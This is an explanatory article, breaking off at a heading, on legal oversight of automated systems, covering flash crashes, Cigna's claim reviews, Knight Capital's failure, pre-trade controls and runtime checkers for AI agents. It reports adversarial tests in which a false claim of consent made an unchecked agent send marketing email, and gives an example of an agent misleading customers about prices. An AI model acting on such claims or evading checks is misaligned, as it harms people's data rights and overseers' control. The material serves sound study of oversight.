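# Legal oversight of automated systems that act too fast or too slowly for people to watch

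## Why some automated systems cannot be watched while they act

Legal oversight of automated systems is the set of duties and powers through which regulators, courts and firms control what software does on someone's behalf. It covers trading programs, automated driving, the software that agencies use to work out benefit payments, and retailers' pricing tools. More recently, it has also covered AI agents, which choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Much of this law began as rules for human brokers, drivers and officials, and its drafters could assume that somebody would see a mistake happening and step in. That assumption fails for some automated systems. A trading program may lose a firm's money before its operator notices, and a benefits formula may underpay thousands of people for years while each payment looks ordinary.

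### Time to harm and time to respond

Whether a person can supervise a system live depends on two quantities. Time to harm is how long the system needs, once it goes wrong, to cause damage that matters. Time to respond is how long people need to notice, decide and intervene. Live supervision works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to intervene < time to harm.

People can prevent harm only if they have time to notice the problem, decide what to do and intervene before the harm occurs. A fast system causes harm too quickly for this. A slow system leaves more time, but people may take too long to notice the problem. When harm builds up over three years and no single moment looks wrong, noticing it can take longer than three years, and nobody starts deciding or intervening until then.

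The table gives orders of magnitude. The time to harm in the trading row and the driver's one second come from measurements. The other entries are rough estimates, and a particular system could fall well outside them.

| System | Time to harm | Time to respond | Why watching fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading algorithm | Milliseconds to seconds | Seconds to minutes | The loss is complete before anyone notices |
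| Automated vehicle | Under a second to a few seconds | About one second for a typical driver, longer for a distracted one | Almost no margin remains for a decision |
| AI agent | Seconds to hours, depending on what it can reach | Minutes to hours if nobody is following the task | A deletion or a payment can go through between two looks |
| Benefit system | Months to years | Months to years, most of it spent noticing | Each payment or demand looks ordinary |
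| Pricing system | Weeks to years, although each price changes in seconds | Months to years | No single price looks wrong |

Someone has to decide how much damage counts as "damage that matters". For a trading firm, the threshold is usually a sum of money fixed beforehand. A wrong benefit payment immediately hurts the person who depends on it, so the long times in that row describe harm across a whole population of claimants.

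### Market events shorter than a human reaction

The best-known measurements at the fast end come from stock prices. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (preprint 2012, journal version 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched millisecond-by-millisecond prices from 2006 to 2011 for many stocks on several exchanges. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8 per cent, and a spike when the same thing happened upwards. They found 18,520 such events that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, or at least twelve per trading day across the market.

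Research on human reactions provides two figures for judging whether a person could have stepped in. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, not counting the time to move a hand. A typical motorist needs about a second to notice something and act on it. One stock-price crash lasted 25 milliseconds, one twenty-sixth of the time the grandmaster needs to recognise checkmate.

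Johnson and colleagues also found that short events differ in kind from longer ones. The sizes of events lasting more than a second follow a power law, in which large moves are rarer than small ones in a fixed proportion. The fit breaks down as shorter events are included, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They interpret this as the point where people drop out and machines alone set the price. In their model, *N* traders each look at the last *m* price movements and follow whichever of their strategies has done best recently, out of 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small. If *m* = 3, there are only 16 strategies, and a hundred traders will crowd onto the same few and move together. Price swings then grow in proportion to *N*, whereas in a less crowded market they grow in proportion to its square root. On this account,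 the swings can occur without a fault in any individual program, so a supervisor who watched one firm's program perfectly could still miss the cause.

That explanation is open to dispute, since the price data did not identify who was trading. According to *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, a single market order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of the events examined, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that programs were reacting to one another. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) examined 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of two later years, again with a limit of 1.5 seconds, and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The increase does not show a steady trend, because 492 of the 2021 events fell on one day, 28 January, during a short squeeze, and 444 of those were in American Airlines shares.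 The paper attributes the events mostly to a lack of liquidity, meaning too few other traders ready to deal near the current price. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the events began, and the biggest jumps tended to come with small trading volumes.

The disagreement matters less for oversight than it might seem, because if Henrichs and colleagues are right, a human trader's order can set off an event that no human can interrupt. They also found that the first 50 to 100 trades afterwards determine whether the price will recover almost fully or only in part, so a supervisor who intervenes after that may have little influence on the recovery.

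The 650 milliseconds and the one second are also generous lower bounds, because a supervisor at a trading firm has to work out which program is causing the problem and whether the price move reflects real news, and then needs the authority to stop the program. *Quantifying instabilities risks in subsecond algorithmic trading*, a paper that the UK government published, gives a similar limit. It says that an operator with a big enough stop button could in principle halt something like the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which took minutes, and perhaps even an event lasting a few seconds, but nothing shorter than a second. This assumes that the operator is already watching the right screen.

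### Speed, volume and opacity

People who say that nobody can supervise an automated system may mean that it acts too fast or too slowly, that it makes too many decisions, or that nobody can follow its reasoning. These problems often occur together, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Opacity is the difficulty of finding out why a system produced a given result. Better explanations and simpler models help with it. Volume is a labour problem, so an insurer with 100,000 claims a month can hire more reviewers or check a sample. Extra staff cannot help with speed, because people cannot divide up the work of watching an action that takes a millisecond.

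A fully transparent system can still act too fast for people to watch. Suppose a trading program's only rule, which is published, is to sell a thousand shares whenever the price has fallen by one per cent in the past second. Anyone can read the rule and predict what the program will do. But if its sales push the price down another one per cent, it sells again, and it can repeat this many times before even a person who understands it completely can intervene.

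The same is true of systems that act too slowly for people to watch. Suppose an agency publishes its formula for a weekly benefit, and an out-of-date allowance in the formula costs each of 50,000 recipients two dollars a week. Every payment follows the formula, yet after a year the recipients have lost a total of $5.2 million. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, used simple arithmetic. Publishing the method lets people check it, but someone still has to look at the total effect.

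### Why adding a human reviewer often fails

Lawmakers usually respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person in the process. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that prescribe some form of human oversight for public sector algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes alone. The best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Other rules are stricter, such as Washington State's, which allows state agencies some uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

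Green found two flaws in policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Most research on how people work with algorithms suggests that people cannot reliably provide this oversight, partly because they rely too heavily on the software's advice. The policies also make algorithms look safe, so agencies can adopt bad ones, and when one does harm, the junior official who was supposed to catch the error tends to be blamed. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

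Many of the decisions in Green's survey give the reviewer time to think. A judge, for example, can spend a few minutes considering a risk score. The evidence that reviewers defer too much therefore applies even when they have time, so slowing a system down to human pace would not by itself make the review good.

Lawmakers partly recognised this problem in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily), disregard its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions on public benefits but leaves out securities trading, which has its own rules. Article 14 does not specify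 how quickly a person must be able to act. A stop button may well satisfy its wording, but if harm occurs before a person can respond, the button can prevent only further harm.

At one health insurer, a review could contain very little and still count as one. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported from internal records that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The company's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) process picks out claims whose diagnosis codes do not fit its criteria for the test or treatment and sends them to a company doctor for sign-off. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors did not open patients' files.

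Reviewing 300,000 denials takes doctors 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or nearly eighty doctors working full time for the two months. The problem is volume, since the matching rule is simple and a bill for a blood test doesn't need an answer within a second.

Cigna disputes this account. In its answer to a lawsuit over the process, it denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and described it as a way to ease payment for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments (Cigna, 2025). In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides signed, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors could review claims efficiently because they relied on coverage policies that already reflected the medical literature. It also said the doctors would overturn a denial on appeal if they received evidence of medical need.

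If the medical judgment really happens when the company writes its coverage policy, a quick look at each claim may miss little. But then the policy needs to be examined, and the doctor's sign-off adds hardly any protection. A reviewer who sees only the same codes as the software can catch a mismatch in the codes but will miss whatever appears only in the patient's file.

The lawsuit, which patients brought in July 2023, has not settled any of this. They rely on ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefit plans, and on a California law that lets only licensed physicians deny claims on medical grounds. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He let three of the six plaintiffs continue with a claim that Cigna had breached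 its duty to run the plans in their members' interest, and two of those three with a claim under California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News quoted his view that a review in which "a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plain language of the plan. On a motion to dismiss, a court takes the plaintiffs' main allegations as true, so no judge has yet ruled on what the doctors did or how long they took.

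Another plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, leaving two. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The court had not certified a class, and the parties proposed to file their arguments on certification between October 2026 and March 2027. The existing schedule sets the trial for November 2027, more than five years after the denials that Rucker and colleagues reported.

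### Speed as a legal problem of its own

Chesterman, in *Move Fast and Break Things*, argues that much of what people attribute to machine intelligence is an effect of speed, and that speed alone can upset a body of law. Buying shares is lawful, and so is adjusting a price after looking at a competitor's, but regulators cannot control these activities when they are done fast enough. Chesterman describes three such problems. Data crosses borders faster than any one country can police it. Trading programs can disrupt or manipulate a market faster than its managers can react. Pricing software can keep prices high across an industry without the agreement between sellers that competition law has traditionally looked for. Chesterman writes that together these problems create a danger of systems that are "uncontainable, unstoppable, or undetectable".

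One response is to slow the systems down, such as by building delays into trading. Chesterman accepts that this may be the only way to keep using regulatory tools designed for a human timescale, but thinks it would destroy much of the systems' value and cannot last while computers keep getting faster. Chesterman prefers new rules and institutions, with some role for AI systems in investigating breaches and upholding the law. The claim that slowing down cannot last is the weakest part of the argument. A legislature can require a pause when an order reaches the exchange however fast processors become, just as it can set speed limits however powerful engines become. Whether the benefits of a pause outweigh its drawbacks will vary between markets.

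Chesterman focuses on regulators who cannot keep up, but Susser (2022) argues in *Decision Time* that the speed of a decision matters even when everyone can keep up and the answer is accurate. Susser separates four aspects of speed: how long a decision takes, when it comes in an activity, how often it recurs, and how people experience its pace. In the clearest illustration, a social media user calls someone a bastard and threatens to kill him. A filter that judges the message at once will classify it as a threat. An hour later, the replies may show that the sender was a friend who had just walked into his own surprise party. A better filter would not have helped, because the replies had not been written yet. A speeding offence, by contrast, can be judged from a single instant.

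Fast decisions can also shift burdens onto other people, which Susser calls displacement. Cigna's process looks like an example, even as the company describes it. If a doctor signs a denial quickly and will reverse it when better information arrives, the patient has to find that information, and must first realise that an appeal is worth making. Rucker and colleagues open their report with a patient who was himself a physician and was contesting the denial of a $350 vitamin D test.

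Susser's argument implies a limit on what software can safely decide beforehand, though Susser does not claim that speed is always bad. A check that runs before an act can use only the facts that exist at that point, so it suits a rule about the size of an order much better than a rule about what somebody meant.

### What can replace live watching

Lawmakers and firms have four main instruments that do not depend on a person watching. One is an automated compliance check, which is software that tests an action or a record against a legal rule without a person deciding the case. It can block an action before it happens or find breaches afterwards in stored records. Another is a log, which is a record of events that the system makes automatically as it runs. A log does not prevent anything, but later investigators will depend on it.

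Audit and adjudication both happen after the system has acted. An audit is a structured examination of a system or its records against stated criteria. It is usually periodic and done by someone other than the operators, and it can find patterns that no single case shows. In adjudication, a court, tribunal or regulator decides a particular dispute about past events. This generally requires someone who knows that the system affected them and can show it. In the Cigna case, three of the original six plaintiffs could not show it. Cigna presented evidence that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letter existed for these three. They had no records to rebut this, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that they could not sue over a process that had never handled their claims.

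Systems that act too fast for people to watch depend heavily on checks made beforehand. Suppose a trading program places one order every millisecond, and a fault makes every order lose the same small amount. The firm has set a limit on its total loss, which the program reaches in two seconds, after 2,000 orders. A person needs ten seconds to notice, decide and intervene. By then the program has placed 10,000 orders and lost five times the limit.

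Even if an alarm sounded at the first bad order, the person would still act eight seconds too late. The firm could slow the program to one order every five milliseconds, or cut each order to a fifth of its size, but losses would then reach the limit in exactly ten seconds, which leaves no margin. If the firm will do neither, it must decide when to stop trading before the program starts. Software can then check each order before sending it, by adding the worst loss the order could cause to the losses so far and the losses that open orders might bring. If the total exceeds the limit, the software refuses the order. It has less than a millisecond to do this. People still set the limit, define what counts as a loss and decide who may lift the block, but they must do so before trading opens.

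## Checking each action automatically before it takes effect

Software can refuse an order in under a millisecond only if someone has already turned the legal rule into a calculation. To do that, someone must choose the condition to test, the data the test needs, the threshold, and what happens to the action afterwards. The programming is often simple, but it is harder to decide how to express the law's words as numbers and to accept what those numbers leave out.

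### From a legal rule to a check

EU trading law requires firms to keep orders with an "uncommonly large order value" out of the market. An experienced broker could use judgment to identify these orders, but a firm that checks orders with software has to build a substitute for that judgment.

The check multiplies the order's price by its quantity and compares the result with a maximum for that share. It needs the price, the quantity, the identity of the share and perhaps an exchange rate. Some orders have no price because the trader will accept whatever the market offers. For these orders, the firm must choose a substitute, such as the last traded price, and decide how old that price may be.

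The firm interprets the law when it sets the threshold. It might choose a flat €500,000, or twenty times the median order in that share over the past three months. Both are defensible readings of "uncommonly large", but they will block different orders.

An automatic check can allow an action, deny it or escalate it to a person. For example, a trading firm with a flat limit of €500,000 would block an order for 30,000 shares at €20, which is worth €600,000. The firm could instead send orders between €500,000 and €1 million to a risk manager and refuse anything bigger. It also needs to decide what the check does when data is missing. If the price feed fails and the software refuses every order (programmers call this failing closed), the firm may be unable to sell shares that are losing value. If the software lets orders through, they go unchecked while the price feed is down.

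A trader can defeat this check by splitting the €600,000 order into two halves. The remedy is a cumulative limit. Let *E* be the value of the positions the firm already holds, *O* the value of orders it has sent that have not yet traded, *v* the value of the new order and *L* the limit. The software allows the order only if

*E* + *O* + *v* ≤ *L*.

Leaving out *O* would be a serious mistake in a fast system. If exchanges take 50 milliseconds to confirm a trade and the program sends a €10,000 order every millisecond, a check that counts only confirmed trades always misses the latest €500,000 of orders.

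### What trading firms must check

In the United States, these checks are required by the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. The rule applies to broker-dealers, the firms that connect directly to exchanges. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, their controls must deal with erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would exceed the firm's preset limits on total credit and capital. The controls must be "reasonably designed", which lets each firm choose the figures.

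The EU's rules are more specific about the kinds of check. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, governs investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 15 lists the controls that must run before an order reaches a trading venue. The table lists these controls and adds what each is useful for.

| Control | What the software compares | A mistake it catches | What can still get through |
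|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | The order's price with a permitted range for that instrument | A misplaced decimal point | A stream of unwanted orders at normal prices |
| Maximum order value | Price times quantity with a ceiling | An extra zero on an expensive share | The same amount in smaller orders |
| Maximum order volume | The number of shares or contracts with a ceiling | An extra zero on a very cheap share | The same number in smaller orders |
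| Message limit | Orders, changes and cancellations sent to a venue with a maximum | A program stuck in a fast loop | A slow loop, or one large error |
| Execution throttle | The number of times a strategy has run with a maximum | A strategy that repeats when it should have finished | An error on the first run |
| Cumulative exposure | Positions and outstanding orders with a total limit | Small errors that add up | Losses on shares the firm already holds |

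Most of these controls block a single order and let the program keep running. The execution throttle instead disables the trading system until a designated member of staff switches it back on. Article 15 also requires firms to count every order towards the limits as soon as they send it, which deals with the 50-millisecond problem.

A firm may override a block only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk management staff must verify the request and a designated person must authorise it. When clients trade through a firm's market connection, Article 20 requires their orders to pass through the firm's controls, and only the firm may set the limits. Neither RTS 6 nor the US rule specifies what the limits should be.

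### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had a cumulative limit but had not connected it to anything. The main record of what followed is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted in settlement.

The New York Stock Exchange was launching a programme for small investors' orders that morning. Knight had written new code so that its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, could take part. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and stopped Power Peg when needed, and it did not test Power Peg again.

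In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When the market opened, orders carrying the marker reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. The UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* reports that the router could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

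In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so Power Peg started running on those too. Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9.30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. About an hour and a half was ample time to respond if someone had noticed the warning. An automatic check could have been triggered by the same error message and kept the router offline until someone cleared it.

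Spread evenly over 45 minutes, Knight's loss was about $10 million a minute, so it would have reached a $20 million cumulative limit in about two minutes. This is a rough estimate, because part of the loss came later, when Knight disposed of the shares. A limit on exposure would have acted much sooner. Knight ended with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning. At an even rate, its positions would have grown by nearly $150 million a minute and passed $20 million in about eight seconds.

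Limits on the size of individual orders would probably not have helped, because the trades averaged about 100 shares each and no sensible limit would block trades that small. An execution throttle might have worked, since each customer order led to almost 19,000 trades on average.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the stray trades accumulated. But according to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight's risk-monitoring tool was not linked to order entry, so crossing a limit did not stop any orders. Knight also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Checks placed before the router could not catch an error the router itself made. To be useful, a check has to come after the last component that can change or multiply an action.

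The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first case under the Market Access Rule. The agency found that Knight's safeguards were inadequate and that the firm had not properly reviewed whether they worked. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant, according to the enforcement database NYU SEED.

The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the loss, which suggests that a firm's main reason to avoid this kind of accident is the loss itself rather than the fine. The case for a legal duty rests more on harm to others. The law firm Seward & Kissel quotes the rule's aims, which include protecting other market participants and the stability of the financial system. A firm setting its own limits has less reason to consider these.

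### Checking what an AI agent does

An order to buy shares arrives in fixed fields, so software can read the price directly. But much of what an AI agent does is in ordinary language, and whether an action is lawful may depend on something a customer said ten messages earlier. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes C-Trace, a checker built for this problem that tests an agent's actions against four principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

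C-Trace sits between the agent and its tools, such as a customer database or an email service. It records each message and tool call as an event, then labels the event with the kinds of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves. The four tests run on this growing list:

- If an event uses personal data for some purpose, the list must contain an earlier consent to that purpose, unless the operator relies on a legitimate interest instead.
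- Every purpose must be one that the operator declared beforehand.
- A tool call may carry only the kinds of data that its purposes need. If *C* is the set of data in the call and *N* is everything its purposes need, the test is *C* ⊆ *N*.
- Once a person has asked for erasure, no later event may disclose that person's identity.

C-Trace can then forward the action, block it, or remove the offending data and check again. For example, suppose a shopper tells the agent, "I already consented to marketing yesterday," and the agent tries to send a marketing email. C-Trace blocks the email because only the shop's own consent system can create a consent event.

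Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace in four settings: a shop, an airline, a medical records service and a bank that checks new customers' identities. In each setting, they used 400 conversations designed to provoke a violation. They ran the agent on gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, and set it up to carry out requests without objecting. Without a checker, the false claim of consent worked every time at the shop and the bank.

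With C-Trace running and every event labelled correctly, no violation got through and the checker blocked no legitimate request. As the paper acknowledges, the design ensures that every violation is caught if the labels are right and the tests are complete. A more useful experiment added labelling errors. In one version the software missed some of the personal data, and in another it reported data that was not there. The table gives the worst result among the four settings.

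| Rate of labelling errors | Violations missed when data was overlooked | Harmless conversations flagged when data was wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

The tests were fast enough, taking a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, far less than the agent needs to produce a sentence. The weak point is interpreting the conversation, for which the experiment used simple pattern matching. Production software might do better or fail in other ways, so a firm would need to measure the error rate on its own customers' messages before relying on any figure in the table.

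### Attaching legal authority to each act

An agent's operator writes C-Trace's policy, and other companies have no say in it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that such controls determine what an agent can access but not what it has legal authority to do. An agent with permission to contact an approved supplier may still place an order larger than its principal allowed, and the supplier then needs to know whether the order binds anyone.

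Under the proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an organisation would enter each AI agent in an independent registry and link it to a legally responsible person or company. Contracts with machine-readable clauses would set the limits of the agent's authority. A component called the legal interlock would check each act that has legal consequences against those clauses before the agent carries it out.

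Two companies might have a contract that lets their agents trade parts in orders of up to €100,000, while the buyer has authorized its own agent to place orders only up to €50,000. The buyer's interlock would "allow" an order for €30,000 and "deny" one for €120,000, which breaks the contract. It would "escalate" an order for €80,000 to a named person, because the contract permits it but the agent's instructions don't. It would "forward" a case when the answer depends on information held elsewhere, such as how much of the month's budget is left. The seller's interlock would run the shared clauses independently, so neither company has to trust the other's account of the rules.

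Blycha and colleagues call this "judgment written in advance". A person decides beforehand which acts to permit, and software applies that decision at the agent's speed. A learning component could learn from how the responsible person handles escalated cases and narrow the agent's authority, but only people could widen it, through a formal amendment.

AULA would also include legislation, using the version in force when the agent acts, but this is hard in practice. Blycha and colleagues report that most projects to write law as code are pilots, focused on definite rules such as tax calculations and benefit eligibility. Uncoded provisions would go to a designated evaluator, which might be a person or another AI model.

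The architecture is a proposal, and its central claim, that layered checks would make unlawful acts less likely, still needs testing. Blycha and colleagues plan simulations. For now, they cite a study by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who put fixed rules between users and four advanced AI models and scored about 12,600 answers. Every model did better with the rules. The study gives limited support, however, because it covered single answers to questions and excluded agents that take actions. Blycha and colleagues also stand to gain if the system is adopted, since they invite governments and companies to confidential commercial discussions about building it.

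### What cheap compliance would change

Writing and running checks costs money, and lawmakers worry about imposing that cost. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicts that AI will make complying with regulation so much cheaper that lawmakers should treat most rules as imposing no compliance burden. Ohm's "burden" covers the paperwork and skilled office work of reading the rules, assessing risks and writing reports, but not the cost of behaving differently. For example, a shop that may no longer email customers without their consent loses the sales those emails would have brought in, however little the check costs.

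In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) also expect savings, but they think more of the cost will remain. They add that a rule may take effect years before the tools that make compliance cheap are available. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a law comes into force only once software can do most of the compliance work. Their sample clause is for a law on exporting AI models that could help someone engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that a tool can identify the models covered, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 per cent each, at no more than $10,000 per model.

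A one per cent error limit is less strict than it looks when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous enough for the law to cover. A tool at the permitted limits would flag nearly all ten, along with about ten of the 990 harmless ones, so about half its warnings would be wrong. The sample clause partly allows for this by requiring a readable summary that a person can review.

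O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger could also make regulation arrive too late, if the dangerous capability appears before the tool that detects it. This is a serious weakness for irreversible harms. They also suggest that using an approved tool properly could count as evidence of compliance, perhaps through a presumption that a regulator can rebut. Firms that gave the tool misleading information would lose this protection.

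Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, make the strongest claim, that all legal compliance will eventually be computational. They describe two programs working in a loop. An "Inspector" examines an AI system and reports any breach, a "Mechanic" repairs it, for example by correcting the training data or retraining the model, and the Inspector then checks the system again. If the two programs cannot fix the problem, the system might have to pause. The Inspector would need complete and current information, because even data a fraction of a second old could lead to a wrong finding.

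Nobody has built this loop in full. Marino and Lane offer design goals and a way to measure progress, but concede that some of the repairs depend on solving open technical problems. They also say real grey areas in the law would threaten the whole project, because their measurements need a correct answer to compare with.

These predictions are more about whether a firm or an AI system meets its regulatory duties overall than whether a particular action should go ahead. If they prove right, firms will be able to write many more automatic checks for the same money, though cheaper drafting won't make vague rules more precise.

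### Rules that do not fit into code

Many legal duties depend on what someone intended or what was reasonable. One order to sell shares may be lawful and an identical one manipulative, depending on the trader's purpose. The order does not record that purpose, and courts usually have to infer it from evidence afterwards.

AULA leaves such a duty untranslated. The contract keeps the words "act reasonably", and the parties attach a separate, definite rule that software can enforce. In one example, a contract requires an agent to act "as a good agent", and the attached rule makes it call home for instructions five times a day before buying cinema tickets. Software enforces the calls, and a person or a court can decide later whether the agent acted "as a good agent".

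This is a fair account of what code can do, but it means the software enforces a proxy, which can block acceptable actions and allow unacceptable ones. In an example from Blycha and colleagues, an agent stays under its spending ceiling and deals only with approved customers but misleads them about prices. Their architecture allows a second evaluator to judge whether a message is misleading before it is sent, but this helps only to the extent that the evaluator judges well.

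In the C-Trace experiments, Kahani and colleagues used a simple proxy for comparison, a filter that blocked any tool call containing payment details, dates of birth, identity numbers or health data. The filter blocked 98 per cent of ordinary requests at the bank, which legally has to collect such data to identify its customers. It also let through every attack that relied on a false claim of consent, because a marketing email needs only an address, which the filter did not check for.

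C-Trace did better because its tests took account of purpose and earlier events, but it applies only one reading of the law. As a cross-check, Kahani and colleagues gave the text of the relevant GDPR articles to gpt-4o-mini, the same model that ran the agent, and asked it to judge whether violations had occurred. It agreed with their scoring in 88 per cent of a sample of violations, but in only 71 per cent of those about consent. They attribute the lower figure to real ambiguity over when a support service needs consent. A firm that uses the code also adopts its reading of the law, and a data protection authority might disagree with that reading.

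### When the checker is wrong

When a check runs on every action, even a low error rate can produce many errors. If an agent takes a million lawful actions a month and the check wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them, it blocks 10,000. A wrongful block may be trivial or may stop someone's rent payment, so the error rate alone does not measure the harm.

The people affected also need a way to show that the machine made a mistake, which has been difficult with older devices. *AI and Microdirectives*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security by the security technologist Bruce Schneier with Jon Penney, gives the example of breathalysers. Courts across the United States have found serious flaws in the devices and their software, yet defendants struggle to get access to the source code. Manufacturers resist these requests, and the few that succeeded have usually taken years of litigation.

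One advantage of coded rules is that an investigator who has the rule, its version and the input can rerun the decision, because a fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same input. C-Trace has three separately written implementations, one of them meant for outside auditors, and they agreed on every case the researchers compared. This shows that the code does what its authors meant, but if a label was wrong to begin with, all three implementations will repeat the mistake.

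### What perfect enforcement removes

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, object to some automatic checks even if they would work well. Legislators wrote many laws expecting officials to overlook minor breaches and make allowances, so a machine that catches every breach makes those laws harsher without changing their wording. If software makes a breach impossible, people also cannot openly break an unjust law in order to change it, as Gandhi and Martin Luther King did.

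Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce bias and make the treatment of people more consistent. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that officials who automate one of these should deliberately keep human judgment, and some inefficiency, in the others. For instance, a speed camera might record every car while a person decides which drivers to penalise.

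A check that blocks an action before it happens fits this theory poorly, because it detects, judges and acts in a single step. People can exercise judgment only when they draft the rule or override the check. They can build some leniency into the rule's threshold, such as the grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds that red-light cameras often allow.

How much the objection matters depends on who sets the check and whom it binds. A trading firm that blocks its own €600,000 order limits its own freedom and can change the limit, but a check set by a government or a large platform can restrict what other people do or say. Schneier and Penney give the example of copyright enforcement, where bots search the internet and automatically send enormous numbers of takedown notices, and recipients must remove the material or prove that it is lawful. They would confine automated legal instructions to areas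 such as routine administration, where people are less likely to be frightened out of lawful speech.

### Escalation and review

Sending doubtful cases to a person answers several of these objections if the action can wait, as a refund or a contract usually can. A share order often cannot wait, because the price will have moved before the risk manager has read the request. Escalating an order in fast trading therefore amounts to denying it and perhaps trying again. This is one reason to reserve escalation in trading for unusual orders, as the override procedure in RTS 6 does.

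The number of escalations matters as much as their speed. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the software escalates 1 per cent, a reviewer has 100 cases, which take more than eight hours at five minutes each. With ten such agents, the firm needs ten reviewers or much quicker reviews, and the Cigna figures show how quick a review can become. AULA would treat too many escalations as a fault, and respond by narrowing the agent's authority or requiring a second approver. It would also record each approval against a named person, but Blycha and colleagues admit that it cannot ensure that this person thinks carefully.

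Thresholds need regular review because a limit that was sensible when the firm set it may later become unsuitable. If a share's price doubles, a fixed limit on order value permits half as many shares, and staff may start overriding it every day. RTS 6 requires firms to assess their trading systems and controls every year. Any internal auditors must audit the resulting report, and senior management must approve it. Firms must also test each year whether the controls can withstand twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months.

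A yearly review would have come too late for Knight, whose faulty installation was only days old. Article 11 of RTS 6 addresses such cases by requiring a designated person to review every material change before it goes live. For a new router, that review could include using software to compare the code on all eight servers.

Traders and customers complain about blocked actions, and their complaints push limits upwards, but harmful actions that pass the check prompt no such complaints. To find these actions, reviewers also have to sample what the software allowed and compare it with the law itself, including the parts that nobody managed to code.

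## Stopping or slowing a system while it runs

Checks made before a system runs miss problems that their designers did not foresee. If the system starts to do harm while running, an alert can call on a person to decide what to do, or an automatic control can halt it. The people responsible can also slow the system from the start, to a pace at which people can act or fairer rules can work.

Suppose the system does harm at a steady rate *r*, an alert takes *a* seconds to reach someone, and that person takes *d* seconds to decide and act. The harm done before the system stops is

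*r* × (*a* + *d*).

Better alerts reduce *a*, an automatic halt removes *d*, and slowing the system reduces *r*. All three have drawbacks. A person can dismiss a false alert, but a false halt stops useful activity along with the harmful kind. Slowing the system delays harmless actions too, though it works even when nobody has recognised the fault.

### Alerts and the kill function in RTS 6

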